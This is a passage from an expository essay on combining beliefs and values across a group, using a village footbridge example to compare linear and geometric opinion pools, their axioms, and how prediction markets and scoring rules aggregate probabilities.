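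The villagers could have a real disagreement if they all traded on one person's G. Ben can form a view about how likely a bridge is, given that things go well for Ana, and someone who knows more about the railway can correct him. But the village needs a price conditional on things going well for the village. The villagers would need the village's utilities before they could define that event in this way, and the value market was supposed to provide those utilities.

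People who think there are evaluative facts to discover can avoid this circle. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, describe each world as a pair made up of the ordinary facts and the facts about what is good. Suppose that either a lively village is better and Ana's utilities are correct, or a quiet one is better and Ben's are. The chance of G then depends on both kinds of fact, and G can be the same proposition for everyone.

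If Ana is 90 per cent sure that lively is better, a bridge with the station is worth 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 82 to her, and a bridge without it is worth 18. At her odds on the railway, the bridge is worth 69.2, still well above 55. If an argument reduces her confidence to 50 per cent, the bridge is worth 50 with or without the station, and she turns against it even though her expectations about trains have not changed. On this view, she and Ben disagree about one question, and at most one of them is right.

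Bradley and List use the same division to answer Lewis. If ordinary facts are independent of facts about what is good, learning an ordinary fact never changes anyone's confidence about what is good, so the independence in step 3 still holds. Lewis's "A or Å" breaks that independence only because it mixes the two kinds of fact. Bradley and List do not claim that one can always separate them.

Evaluative facts would not guarantee a single G either. *From Values to Probabilities* (Rabinowicz 2015) treats one thing as better than another if people are required to prefer it. If they may prefer either, the two are on a par, as Mozart and Michelangelo perhaps are as artists. If lively and quiet villages are on a par, the evaluative facts permit both Ana's ranking and Ben's.

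People can also learn about their values without discovering any such facts. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, Alex John London and Aydin Mohseni model this as splitting an option into more specific ones that the person had not considered. Suppose the bridge could stand beside Ana's shop or upstream. She values "a bridge" at 74 and thinks the two sites equally likely. She expects to value one site at 84 and the other at 64 once she thinks about it, but she can't yet say which.

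London and Mohseni require an option's current value to equal its expected value after reflection, and Ana's 74 meets this requirement. But if she could choose the site, she could take the better one, and would expect to end up with 84. London and Mohseni prove more generally that if a person meets this requirement and is uncertain what she will find, splitting one of her best options raises the expected value of her eventual choice. The calculation leaves out the time and effort of thinking.

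The requirement gives Q a subject even if there are no evaluative facts, because Ana's present valuation is also a forecast of her own considered one, though it is still a forecast about Ana. In London and Mohseni's main example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange and at first see no advantage in dividing it. On reflection, the arborist finds that she mainly wants the seeds, and the baker finds that he mainly wants the rind. Both gain from this discovery because their values differ. If both had found that they wanted the rind, they would still have been competing for it.

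## Rules for combining several probability measures

Ana's Q and Ben's Q may be beliefs about different things, but both are probability measures, which is all a pooling rule requires. The village could therefore apply any pooling rule to its Qs as easily as to its Ps, though the result might not make sense. Statisticians and philosophers usually judge pooling rules by stating axioms, which are conditions a good rule should meet, and proving which rules meet them. They chose these axioms for beliefs, so each one needs checking again for values.

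### The two pools

Suppose n people hold the measures P₁ to Pₙ over the same worlds, with weights w₁ to wₙ that are never negative and total 1. The linear pool gives an event A the probability

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

The geometric pool gives a world x the probability

P(x) = c × P₁(x)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ

where c is the rescaling factor. An event's probability is then the sum over its worlds. A prediction market can produce either pool, depending on how its traders bet.

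For example, three firms have bid to build the footbridge, and Ana and Ben disagree about which bid is lowest. The pools in the table give their probabilities equal weight.

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Ben | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| Linear pool | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Geometric pool | 0.388 | 0.224 | 0.388 |

The geometric averages are 0.346, 0.2 and 0.346, which add up to 0.893. Rescaling them to sum to 1 raises firm 2's probability to 0.224, although both villagers put it at 0.2.

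### Pooling one event at a time

With a linear pool, the village can work out its probability for one event without asking about any other. The axiom of eventwise independence makes this a requirement. For each event A there must be a function D_A such that

P(A) = D_A(P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A))

One axiom says that the pooled probability of an event is a function only of the members' probabilities for that event, though the function may differ from event to event. Another, zero preservation, says that if every member gives an event probability 0, its pooled probability is also 0. Kevin McConway in 1981 and Carl Wagner in 1982 showed that if there are at least three worlds and the rule has to work for any measures the members might hold, only linear pools satisfy both axioms.

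This follows because probabilities add. If A and B cannot both happen, the group's probability for "A or B" must be its probability for A plus its probability for B. If everyone gives B a probability of zero, then by zero preservation the group does too, so the function for "A or B" must be the same as the function for A. Repeating this step shows that every event has the same function D, and that D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y) for any two lists of members' probabilities x and y that can occur together. A function that adds in this way and is never negative must be a weighted sum. The weights total 1 because every member, and the group, gives the whole set of worlds probability 1.

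In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) give two practical arguments for eventwise independence. It lets a committee split a large question into small ones, and it prevents anyone from changing the committee's probability for snow by adding hail to the agenda. They also object that the axiom covers artificial events such as "snow or wind". There seems to be no reason why the group's probability for that event should ignore what members think about snow and wind separately.

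Protection against changes to the agenda is attractive for values, because nobody could alter the village's Q for a bridge by listing an upstream bridge and a downstream bridge separately. However, a person's Q for an event reveals little by itself about how much she wants it. A Q of 0.5 could come from someone who gives the bridge a probability of 0.5 and doesn't care whether it happens, or from someone who gives it a probability of 0.25 and considers it twice as good as her average prospect. Eventwise independence requires the village to treat these two people alike when it pools Q, which is reasonable only if it also pools P and reads the two results together. Ana's Q for the bridge also depends on her other utilities, because of the rescaling. If she came to like the village without a bridge as much as with one, her Q for the bridge would fall from 0.574 to 0.5, even though she liked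 the bridge no less.

Zero preservation is a weaker requirement on Q. If no utilities are negative, Q(A) is zero only if each world in A is impossible or has the lowest possible utility, zero. If everyone ranks A at the bottom in this way, the group should too. But the axiom will seldom apply, because anyone can remove her zeros by adding a constant to all her utilities.

### Pooling before or after the news

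A clerk now lets slip that firm 3's bid was not the lowest. The villagers could pool their probabilities first and update the result, or each could update first and then pool. The next axiom says that the order must not matter. If F(P₁, …, Pₙ) is the pooled measure and E is the news, then

F(P₁(· | E), …, Pₙ(· | E)) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)(· | E)

The linear pool breaks this rule. Pooling first gives firm 1 a probability of 0.4 and firm 2 a probability of 0.2, so firm 1's probability after the news is 0.4/0.6, or 0.667. If Ana and Ben update first, Ana gives firm 1 a probability of 0.75 and Ben gives it 0.5, and their average is 0.625.

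| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights throughout | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| Geometric pool, equal weights throughout | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Linear pool, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 after the news | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The geometric pool passes the test because updating multiplies all of a person's probabilities for the remaining outcomes by the same number, which is 1/0.8 for Ana and 1/0.4 for Ben. The geometric averages of their probabilities therefore all rise by one common factor, and rescaling the averages to sum to 1 removes it.

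The linear pool also fails in other cases. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew 2025) sets out a theorem that Albert Madansky proved in 1964. For two people with fixed weights, the two orders give the same probability for A only if one person has all the weight, both gave the news the same probability, or both give A the same probability after hearing the news. Ana and Ben meet none of these conditions.

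A group that breaks the axiom can end up with a guaranteed loss. *Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) gives the example of a company whose board has two equal blocs. One bloc gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory a 1/3 chance, and the other bloc reverses these chances. Both think the two outcomes are independent, so both give a 5/9 chance that exactly one factory succeeds. The board uses the linear pool, which also gives 5/9, and pays $20,000 for a bet that returns $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds.

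A year later the anvil factory has failed. The blocs' average probability that the balloon factory will fail too is 1/2, so the board pays $18,000 for a bet that returns $37,000 if it does. The board has now spent $38,000 and will collect $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory fails. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the broker would have sold the board a matching bet on the balloon factory succeeding, with the same result. A director betting alone would have refused the second bet in at least one of the two cases.

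The geometric pool avoids the trap by giving each of the four combinations of success and failure a probability of 1/4. The chance that exactly one factory succeeds is then 1/2, and the board turns down the first bet even though every director favours it.

Some news, such as a rumour about firm 3's costs, makes certain worlds more likely without ruling any out. To update on such news, a person multiplies each world's probability by the chance of getting that news in that world, then rescales. External Bayesianity is the axiom that pooling before or after updating gives the same result for this kind of news too. Christian Genest proved in 1984 that only geometric pools satisfy it if the group's probability for a world, before rescaling, depends only on the members' probabilities for that world. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) notes that the weights must total 1. Dietrich and List consider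 Genest's condition on the group's probability technical and not compelling in itself. Without that condition, other rules also satisfy the axiom, including geometric pools whose weights vary with the members' initial opinions.

Defenders of linear pooling can reply that the weights should change after the news. Ana had given what the clerk revealed a probability of 0.8, and Ben had given it 0.4. If the village multiplies each person's weight by that probability and rescales, the weights become 2/3 and 1/3. Firm 1's pooled probability is then 2/3 × 0.75 + 1/3 × 0.5, or 0.667, the same as when the village pools first. Elkin and Pettigrew credit Howard Raiffa with the general result and find it intuitive, since Ana now has the better record.

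*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports a different reply from Dennis Lindley and from Genest and Zidek in *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986). They argue that a pooled distribution is not any single person's belief, so it need not behave like one. That may be enough for a summary of expert opinion, but it does not help a village that wants to make a series of decisions as one agent.

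The updating axiom is also reasonable for Q. Nesov had each person update Q by Bayes's rule. The village's relative valuation of the remaining possibilities should not depend on whether the news came before or after the pooling. If it did, whoever controlled the timing of the news could influence the decision.

The repair to the linear pool means something different for Q. Suppose the figures 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 are Qs, and that Ana and Ben agree that each firm is equally likely to get the job. Then Ana likes firm 1's design three times as much as either of the others, and Ben feels the same about firm 3's. Neither was better at predicting that firm 3 would drop out. On a scale where each person's average utility is 1, Ana's utilities for firms 1 and 2 were 1.8 and 0.6, and Ben's were both 0.6. After firm 3 drops out, rescaling to a new average of 1 reduces Ana's to 1.5 and 0.5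 and raises both of Ben's to 1. Changing the weights to 2/3 and 1/3 only reverses this accidental change of units.

If the villagers also disagree about probabilities, the adjustment also gives whoever predicted the news better more influence over the village's values. This happens because the village would multiply each person's weight by her Q for the news, which is her probability for the news times its desirability. Although a good record is a reason to trust Ana's next forecast, it doesn't justify giving her taste in bridges more weight.

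### Agreed independence

Two events A and B are independent for a person if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), so learning that one occurred doesn't change her probability for the other. Independence preservation requires that two events be independent for the group if they are independent for every member.

The company board shows how a linear pool can fail this test. Both blocs think the two factories' outcomes are independent, and each gives a 2/9 chance that both succeed. The linear pool keeps the 2/9 but gives each factory a 1/2 chance of success, so independence would require 1/4. Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner proved in 1983 that, with five or more worlds, no eventwise independent rule preserves independence, except degenerate ones such as letting a single member decide. Genest and Wagner extended the problem to a much wider class of rules in 1987. Russell and colleagues report that Genest and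 Wagner showed that the equally weighted geometric pool preserves independence with up to four worlds but not with more. This is why it preserves independence for the board.

Since almost every rule violates the axiom, many authors doubt it. Russell and colleagues give an example from Wagner. For anyone who thinks a die is fair, rolling an even number is independent of rolling a multiple of three. Someone else may think the die is loaded in a way that happens to leave those two events independent. It is hard to see why a compromise between them should preserve this coincidence. Dietrich and List would preserve only independence that reflects what causes what. Elkin and Pettigrew take the axiom more seriously, because Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli showed that a group that violates it will accept some set of bets on which it is sure to lose.

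The axiom is much harder to defend for values. Suppose the village may build a bridge, a playground, both or neither, and Ana thinks the four outcomes equally likely. Her utilities are 1 for neither, 3 for either one alone and 9 for both. Her Q is then 3/4 for the bridge, 3/4 for the playground and 9/16 for both, so the two projects are independent in Q. If she adds 4 to every utility, her preferences stay the same, but her Q becomes 5/8 for each project and 13/32 for both. The projects are no longer independent, since independence would require 25/64 for both. The axiom would therefore have the group preserve an independence that depends on where Ana puts the zero of her utility scale, which has no effect on her preferences.

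### When members agree about one event

Russell and colleagues take the updating axiom as fixed and ask what else a rule can satisfy, assuming at least three worlds. Eventwise independence leads to linear pooling, which obeys the updating axiom only when one member has all the weight. A rule can therefore satisfy both conditions only if one member dictates the result.

They then drop eventwise independence and try three other conditions. Anonymity means the group's opinion doesn't depend on which member holds which opinion. Neutrality means the rule treats all worlds alike, so swapping two worlds in everyone's opinions swaps them in the group's. Unanimity means that if everyone gives an event the same probability, so does the group. No rule satisfies all three conditions and the updating axiom.

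The proof for two people and three worlds uses these opinions:

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |
| The other member | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |
| Group | 5/14 | 5/14 | 2/7 |

Swapping the two people and then swapping worlds 1 and 2 restores the original table. Anonymity and neutrality therefore require the group to give those two worlds the same probability. Unanimity requires it to give world 3 a probability of 2/7, which leaves 5/14 for each of the others.

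Now both members learn that world 1 is false. One then gives worlds 2 and 3 probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and the other gives them 1/3 and 2/3. The same symmetry requires the group to give each world 1/2. But updating the group's earlier probabilities gives 5/9 and 4/9, so the updating axiom fails. Russell and colleagues show that, for a group of two, the conflict remains even without neutrality.

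The geometric pool avoids this problem by giving up unanimity about single events, though it still adopts any complete measure that everyone shares. Russell and colleagues argue that only weighted geometric rules combine updating and neutrality with continuity, meaning that small changes in members' opinions never make the group's opinion jump. Dietrich (2019), in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, corrects the details of this claim: the number of worlds must be finite, at least one weight must be above zero, and there must be at least one world that everyone considers possible. If the rule must also cover groups with no such world, the only rules left are those that let one member's opinions determine the group's.

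Ana and Ben agree about the bridge in this way, since each gives it a probability P of 0.5 and a Q of 0.574. Suppose the worlds are "bridge and station", "bridge, no station" and "no bridge". With equal weights, the geometric pool lowers the bridge's P to 0.444 and its Q to 0.304. A linear pool leaves both unchanged.

Ana and Ben agree on a Q value of 0.574, but for opposite reasons. Mongin warned about this kind of spurious unanimity, and the village has little reason to preserve it. Although overruling an agreed Q can seem even odder than overruling an agreed probability, unanimity is therefore easier to give up for Q than for P, so the impossibility theorem is a smaller problem for pooling values than for pooling beliefs.

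More seriously, the geometric pool depends on how finely the village describes the worlds. Suppose the village splits "no bridge" into two worlds, one where the station reopens and one where it doesn't. Neither Ana nor Ben cares about trains if there is no bridge, but the pooled probability of a bridge returns to 0.5 and the bridge's pooled Q rises from 0.304 to 0.353. Whoever drew up the list of worlds would therefore have some power over the village's values.

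### Shared evidence and private evidence

Dietrich and List argue that the choice of rule for beliefs should depend on where the opinions came from. If all the members have the same evidence but interpret it differently, the group should adopt any opinion they all share, and new evidence will reach them all. This makes unanimity about the complete measure and external Bayesianity plausible, which supports geometric pooling.

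When members have private evidence, their agreement may be a reason for the group to move further from its starting probability than any member did. Dietrich (2004), in *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information*, gives a formula for members who start with the same probability and then receive separate evidence that is independent given the truth. It multiplies the members' final probabilities for each hypothesis, divides by the shared starting probability once for every member after the first, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose two people both end up at 0.75. The group should be at 0.9 if they started at 0.5, because each has found evidence in favour, but at 0.5 if they started at 0.9, because each has found evidence against.

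*A theory of Bayesian groups* shows that when news favours some worlds without ruling any out, no rule can update correctly both on what everyone learns and on what only one person learns. The first requires geometric weights that total 1, while the second requires every member to have a weight of 1. Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, conclude that groups should combine evidence instead of bare probabilities. Someone who has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses and someone who has seen 3 in 10 may both give the next toss a 0.3 probability of heads, but new tosses should change their estimates by very different amounts. The group also needs to know whether they watched any of the same tosses.

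Geometric pooling can still suit some kinds of private evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben both start out thinking that four worlds are equally likely. Ana then learns that world 1 is false, and Ben learns that world 2 is false. The geometric pool gives worlds 3 and 4 a probability of 1/2 each, which is what anyone who knew both facts should believe. The equally weighted linear pool gives worlds 1 and 2 a probability of 1/6 each, although Ana has ruled out the first and Ben the second. Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, prove that, under certain assumptions, geometric pooling is the only method that agrees with full Bayesian learning in cases like this.

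The example works because a geometric pool gives a world probability zero whenever any member with positive weight does. Critics usually count this as a defect. Baccelli and Stewart reply that if people start from the same probabilities and learn only truths, a zero means that somebody has discovered that the world is not the actual one, and the others should accept it.

That defence does not work for Q. Ana can reduce her Q for the world with a bridge but no station to zero just by subtracting 10 from all her utilities. The geometric pool then gives that world a Q of zero for the whole village, even though it is Ben's favourite and Ana has learned nothing new about it.

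The argument for making a combined probability more extreme than any individual's does not carry over to tastes either. Suppose Ana and Ben each give a bridge a probability of 0.5 and a Q of 0.6. Multiplying their Qs and rescaling would give 0.69, a stronger preference than either of them has. That would make sense if there were a fact about whether a bridge is good and each had separate evidence that it is, as there could be on Bradley and List's view of values. But if they both just like bridges a little, the village has no reason to want one more than they do.

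## How a prediction market combines beliefs

Using a pooling rule means choosing weights and trusting people to report their opinions honestly. A prediction market requires neither, because trading produces a price that is already a mixture of the traders' beliefs. The kind of mixture depends mainly on the traders' attitudes to risk.

### Traders with logarithmic utility

Suppose a contract pays £1 if the station reopens and costs p. A trader has wealth w, gives the station a probability of r, and buys x contracts. She will have w + (1 − p)x if the station reopens and w − px if it stays closed. Logarithmic utility means that each doubling of her money is worth the same to her, so she chooses x to maximise

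r × ln(w + (1 − p)x) + (1 − r) × ln(w − px)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = w(r − p) ÷ p(1 − p)

A negative x means that she sells. For every buyer there is a seller, so the traders' values of x must sum to zero. The divisor p(1 − p) is the same for everyone and drops out, which leaves

p = (sum of w × r over the traders) ÷ (sum of w over the traders)

The price is therefore a linear pool in which each trader's weight is her share of the money. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) derives the same price for traders who follow the Kelly criterion. This betting rule maximises the long-run growth rate of a trader's money, and following it amounts to having logarithmic utility.

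Suppose Ana has £60 and still gives the station a 0.8 chance, while Ben has £40 and has raised his estimate from 0.2 to 0.3. The price is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, and Ana buys 50 contracts from Ben for £30.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Money before trading | £60 | £40 |
| Probability that the station reopens | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Contracts held at a price of 60p | 50 | −50 |
| Money if the station reopens | £80 | £20 |
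| Money if it stays closed | £30 | £70 |

The last two rows follow Bayes's rule if we assume that one of the two is the right person to trust and treat their shares of the money as the starting probabilities, 0.6 for Ana and 0.4 for Ben. If the station reopens, the probability that Ana is the one to trust becomes 0.6 × 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or 0.8, which matches her £80. If it stays closed, that probability becomes 0.6 × 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.3, which matches her £30.

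Raiffa's repair to the linear pool reweights people in the same way as a market's payouts do, but the village would have to calculate the new weights itself.

### What such a market learns

If Ana and Ben bet on a series of similar events with the same probabilities each time, and the first three all happen, Ana will have about £97 of their £100. The price of the fourth contract will be about 0.78, although neither has changed their mind.

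Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated this on a larger scale, with 100 traders who started with equal money and held fixed probabilities drawn at random. In one run the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and after those rounds the richest traders were those whose probability was near 2/3. Over 150 rounds the price closely followed the fraction of rounds so far in which the event had happened.

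They also prove a guarantee that holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. It measures accuracy by log loss. A forecaster who gave probability r to what actually happened loses ln(1/r), so Ana loses 0.22 if the station reopens and Ben loses 1.20. If L is the market's total loss over many rounds and Lᵢ is the total loss of a trader who began with a share wᵢ of the money, then

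L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ)

Each settlement multiplies a trader's share of the money by her probability for the outcome divided by the market's probability. After any number of rounds, her share is wᵢ multiplied by e to the power L − Lᵢ. This share cannot exceed 1, so taking logarithms gives the bound.

For a trader who starts with 1 per cent of the money, the bound is ln 100, or about 4.6. Even if she is the best forecaster, the market's total loss can never exceed hers by more than that, so the average gap per round shrinks towards zero. A bad initial division of money therefore does limited harm if there are enough rounds. But the guarantee compares the market only with its own traders, so if they are all poor forecasters, the price may be poor too.

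It also assumes that everyone bets by the Kelly rule. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that if a better forecaster bets some other way, a Kelly bettor with a worse record may end up with the money, and the price will then reflect that bettor's beliefs.

Many gamblers stake only a fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends. The paper shows that this is equivalent to staking the full Kelly amount on a probability between one's own and the market price. If Ana staked half the Kelly amount and Ben staked all of it, her belief would count as if she had £30, and the price would be about 0.51. Such caution is usually sensible. In one online forecasting contest, for example, the simple average of all the predictions beat 99.7 per cent of the participants.

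If all the traders were rational and knew it, each should defer to the price completely. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets*, distinguish two traditions of theory. In one, traders start from the same probabilities but have different evidence. They treat each other's trades as further evidence, and prices converge on a shared conclusion. In the other, traders have the same evidence but start from different probabilities, and the price is a compromise between people who go on disagreeing. A market in values is closer to the second. If Ben sells contracts on the station, Ana may wonder what he knows about the railway, but if he sells contracts on a lively village, she has no reason to like crowds less.

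### Other attitudes to risk

Pennock and Wellman (1997), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, studied traders with constant absolute risk aversion, who feel the same about a £10 gamble however rich they are. The utility of an amount y is then −e^(−cy), where a larger c means more aversion to risk. The same calculation as before gives

x = (1/c) × (log-odds of r − log-odds of p)

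where the log-odds of a probability r are ln(r/(1 − r)). Requiring the purchases to sum to zero makes the log-odds of the price a weighted average of the traders' log-odds. That is a geometric pool, with weights proportional to 1/c, the traders' tolerance for risk. If Ana and Ben are equally tolerant, the price is 0.567. Storkey (2011), in *Machine Learning Markets*, derives the equally weighted version for any number of outcomes.

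Pennock and Wellman see this as an answer to a standard complaint about opinion pools, that nobody can say what it means for one expert to deserve twice the weight of another. In the market, it means that the first expert will accept twice as much risk. Together, the traders act like a single trader whose belief is the price and whose risk tolerance is the sum of their individual tolerances. The market also treats zeros as the geometric pool does. If Ana were certain that the station would stay closed, she would sell contracts on it without limit and drive the price to zero.

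But unlike in the first market, the pool's weights are fixed, so traders don't gain influence by building a good record. Ana's purchases no longer depend on her wealth, so winning £20 from Ben doesn't increase her influence over the next price.

Risk-neutral traders, who don't mind risk at all, each stake everything they have on whichever side they think is underpriced. Ana spends her £60 on 100 contracts at 60p each. Ben sells them to her, risking 40p on each, which uses up his £40. The price is again 0.60, but it would stay there if Ben's probability fell from 0.3 to 0.05, whereas with logarithmic utility it would fall to 0.50. Storkey describes the risk-neutral price as a wealth-weighted median of beliefs, but this is exact only at a price of 0.5. In general, the price equals the share of the money held by people who think the contract is worth more than it costs. After one round, either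 Ana or Ben has nothing left and can no longer affect any price.

Charles Manski used this kind of market to challenge reading prices as average beliefs. He showed that when traders are indifferent to risk, a price only gives a range for their average belief, as *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) recounts. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that prices are usually close to the average belief in a broad class of models, and equal to it in some.

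### An automated market maker

So far, every buyer has needed a seller at the same moment, and in a village of three there may not be one. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, calls this the thin market problem. If one person knows something about an event and everyone else is aware that they know nothing about it, nobody will bet against her, so the market price never reflects what she knows.

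His solution is the market scoring rule. An ordinary scoring rule pays one forecaster according to the probability she gave to what happened. The logarithmic version pays b × ln(r) plus a constant, where r is that probability and b sets the size of the stakes. Under this rule, a forecaster who cares only about her average winnings does best by reporting her true probability. In the market version there is always one current forecast, and anyone may replace it. Whoever replaces it receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. This makes the rule an automated market maker, because raising the forecast works like buying contracts and lowering it works like selling them.

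Suppose the village council starts the forecast at 0.5 with b at £100. Ana moves it to 0.8, and Ben then moves it to 0.3.

| | Station reopens | Station stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +£47.0 | −£91.6 |
| Ben | −£98.1 | +£125.3 |
| Council | +£51.1 | −£33.6 |

The scores in between cancel out, so the council's gain or loss depends only on the first and last forecasts. The most it can lose is £100 × ln 2, or £69.31, however many people take part. This potential loss subsidises information by giving villagers a reason to trade even if they think the others are equally well informed.

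In this example, however, the rule does not combine the traders' beliefs. Ana and Ben each moved the forecast all the way to their own probability, so the final forecast is Ben's alone. Chakraborty and Das (2015), in *Market Scoring Rules Act As Opinion Pools For Risk-Averse Agents*, show that a risk-averse trader moves the forecast only part of the way to her own belief, so the final forecast reflects the beliefs of everyone who has traded. They prove that for a wide class of scoring rules, this forecast is an opinion pool in a weak sense. It matches the opening forecast and the traders' beliefs when these are all the same, stays between the lowest and highest of them when they differ, and rises if any one of them rises.

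With the logarithmic rule and constant absolute risk aversion, the pool is geometric, so the new log-odds are a weighted average of the trader's log-odds and the previous forecast's. The trader's weight is t/(t + b), where t is her risk tolerance in pounds. If t is £100 for both villagers, each moves the log-odds halfway to their own. Ana raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.667, and Ben then lowers it to 0.481. If Ben trades first, the forecast ends at 0.618.

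The last person to trade gets twice the weight of the one before. Chakraborty and Das think this is reasonable when information improves over time. It would be harder to defend for values, since trading after Ana doesn't make Ben's tastes better informed than hers. Yu and colleagues prove that repeated trading removes this problem for traders with this kind of utility, because the price settles at a geometric mean that doesn't depend on the order in which they traded. For Ana and Ben it would be 0.545, with the council's opening price of 0.5 counting as a third opinion.

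### When money is worth more in one world than another

All these results assume that a pound is worth the same to a trader whether or not the event happens, apart from the effect of her bets. Pennock and Wellman state this assumption. It fails whenever the event itself makes people richer or poorer.

Suppose everyone in the village agrees that the station is as likely to stay closed as to reopen. If it stays closed, trade will suffer and each of them will have £50. Otherwise, each will have £100. With logarithmic utility, an extra pound is worth 1/50 in the first case and 1/100 in the second, which is twice as much when the station stays closed. Each villager compares what a contract costs with the probability that it pays, multiplied by the value of a pound when it does. Nobody wants to trade any further when the prices are in the ratio

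0.5 × 1/50 : 0.5 × 1/100 = 2 : 1

Someone who owns both contracts is certain to receive £1, so the two prices must add up to £1. The closure contract costs 67p and the reopening contract costs 33p, although nobody thinks either outcome is more likely. Everyone wants the closure contract as insurance, but nobody will sell it for 50p, because the seller would have to pay out just when she was poor.

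An outsider who read the 33p price as a forecast would conclude that the village doubted the station would open. The error could be larger. The version of Ana who valued money four times as much if the station stayed closed was indifferent between getting £10 if it opened and getting £10 if it didn't, even though she put the probability of opening at 0.8. In a village of people like her, the contract would cost 50p.

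*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) shows that lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes, like markets, can elicit the wrong probability from someone who has another stake in the event, unless her utility is linear in money. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) lists trading fees, out-of-date quotes and the gap between buying and selling prices among the practical reasons that market prices differ from beliefs.

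### The risk-neutral measure and Q

In finance, these prices are called risk-neutral probabilities, because someone who held them as beliefs and didn't mind risk would think every contract fairly priced. One person's risk-neutral probability for a state of the world is the probability of that state multiplied by the value to her of an extra pound in it, rescaled so that the total across all states is 1 (Nau and McCardle, 1991, *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*).

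Trading makes people's risk-neutral probabilities converge. After their bet at 60p, Ana has £80 if the station reopens and £30 if it doesn't. Her products are 0.8/80 and 0.2/30, a ratio of 0.6 to 0.4. Ben's are 0.3/20 and 0.7/70, which give the same ratio. They still disagree just as much about whether the station will reopen, but each has bet until another contract at 60p is no longer worth buying or selling.

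Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler called this result "startling and unreasonable" because it makes people's real beliefs so hard to recover from a market. Nau and McCardle are less troubled, because they think the product of belief and marginal value is all that anyone can observe in a market and all that a theory of economic behaviour needs. They accept that an observer could not tell whether Ana had learned something or merely hedged a risk. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory has a similar ambiguity, since several pairs of measures fit the same preferences.

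The risk-neutral measure, which real markets quote every day, is the kind of measure Nesov needs, because it is made by multiplying probability by value. The arithmetic is the same as for Q, with the value of an extra pound in place of utility. *Arbitrage, State Prices and Portfolio Theory* (Dybvig and Ross, 2003) calls a state's price divided by its probability the state-price density. This density is proportional to the value of an extra pound in that state, just as Q divided by P is proportional to utility.

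But the two kinds of value often point in opposite directions. The table compares them for a villager who cares only about money.

| | Station reopens | Station stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Money | £100 | £50 |
| Utility (natural logarithm of money) | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Q | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Value of an extra pound | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Risk-neutral probability | 0.33 | 0.67 |

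Q gives extra weight to the world she would prefer to live in, whereas the risk-neutral measure gives extra weight to the world where she would most need money. Adding a constant to her utilities changes Q but not the risk-neutral measure, because the constant does not affect how much an extra pound is worth to her.

Trade brings Ana and Ben to the same risk-neutral measure because each contract Ana buys makes a further pound worth less to her in the world where that contract pays. But trade has no similar tendency to bring her Q and Ben's together, because buying contracts does not make her like crowds any less.

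The contracts also pay out on the railway's decision, whereas contracts on Q would have to pay out on an event such as things going well for the village. The villagers' needs affect the price only through what they are willing to pay, and nobody has to rule on how much a pound was worth to Ana.

### Why the contracts have to pay out

Ana and Ben need only expect the contract to be settled to set a price of 60p, but the price can improve only if the contract is actually settled. Until trains stop at the station or the deadline passes, Ana's share of the money stays at 60 per cent, however well she forecasts. If the contract were never settled, the guarantee that Beygelzimer and colleagues prove would have no outcomes to apply to. Hanson likewise designed his market scoring rule for variables that people can verify afterwards.

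A long wait for settlement distorts prices. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) points out that many markets hold traders' money until settlement, so traders can't use it elsewhere. If money could earn 5 per cent a year, a contract certain to pay £1 in a year would be worth only about 95p today.

Settlement also doesn't reward only accuracy. In the village that agreed on even chances, an outsider unaffected by the station's closure could sell contracts on closure at 67p and gain an average of 17p on each, without knowing anything the villagers didn't. The gain would be her fee for providing insurance. Money moves reliably towards better forecasters only when contracts are settled repeatedly and traders have little else to gain or lose from the result. The villagers have a lot to gain or lose from the decision about the bridge, and there is not yet any way to settle a market in their values.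 The market's price could still pool their Qs, but under logarithmic utility each villager's Q would be weighted by the money they brought on the first day.

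## What happens to group preferences when members disagree about the facts

A formula or a market can always produce a P and a Q for the village, but the ranking that P and Q imply should meet the Pareto condition. When the villagers agree about the facts, this condition fits well with expected utility theory and determines the form of the group's values. But it can leave the group unable to have beliefs of its own if the villagers disagree about the facts.

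### Harsanyi's theorem

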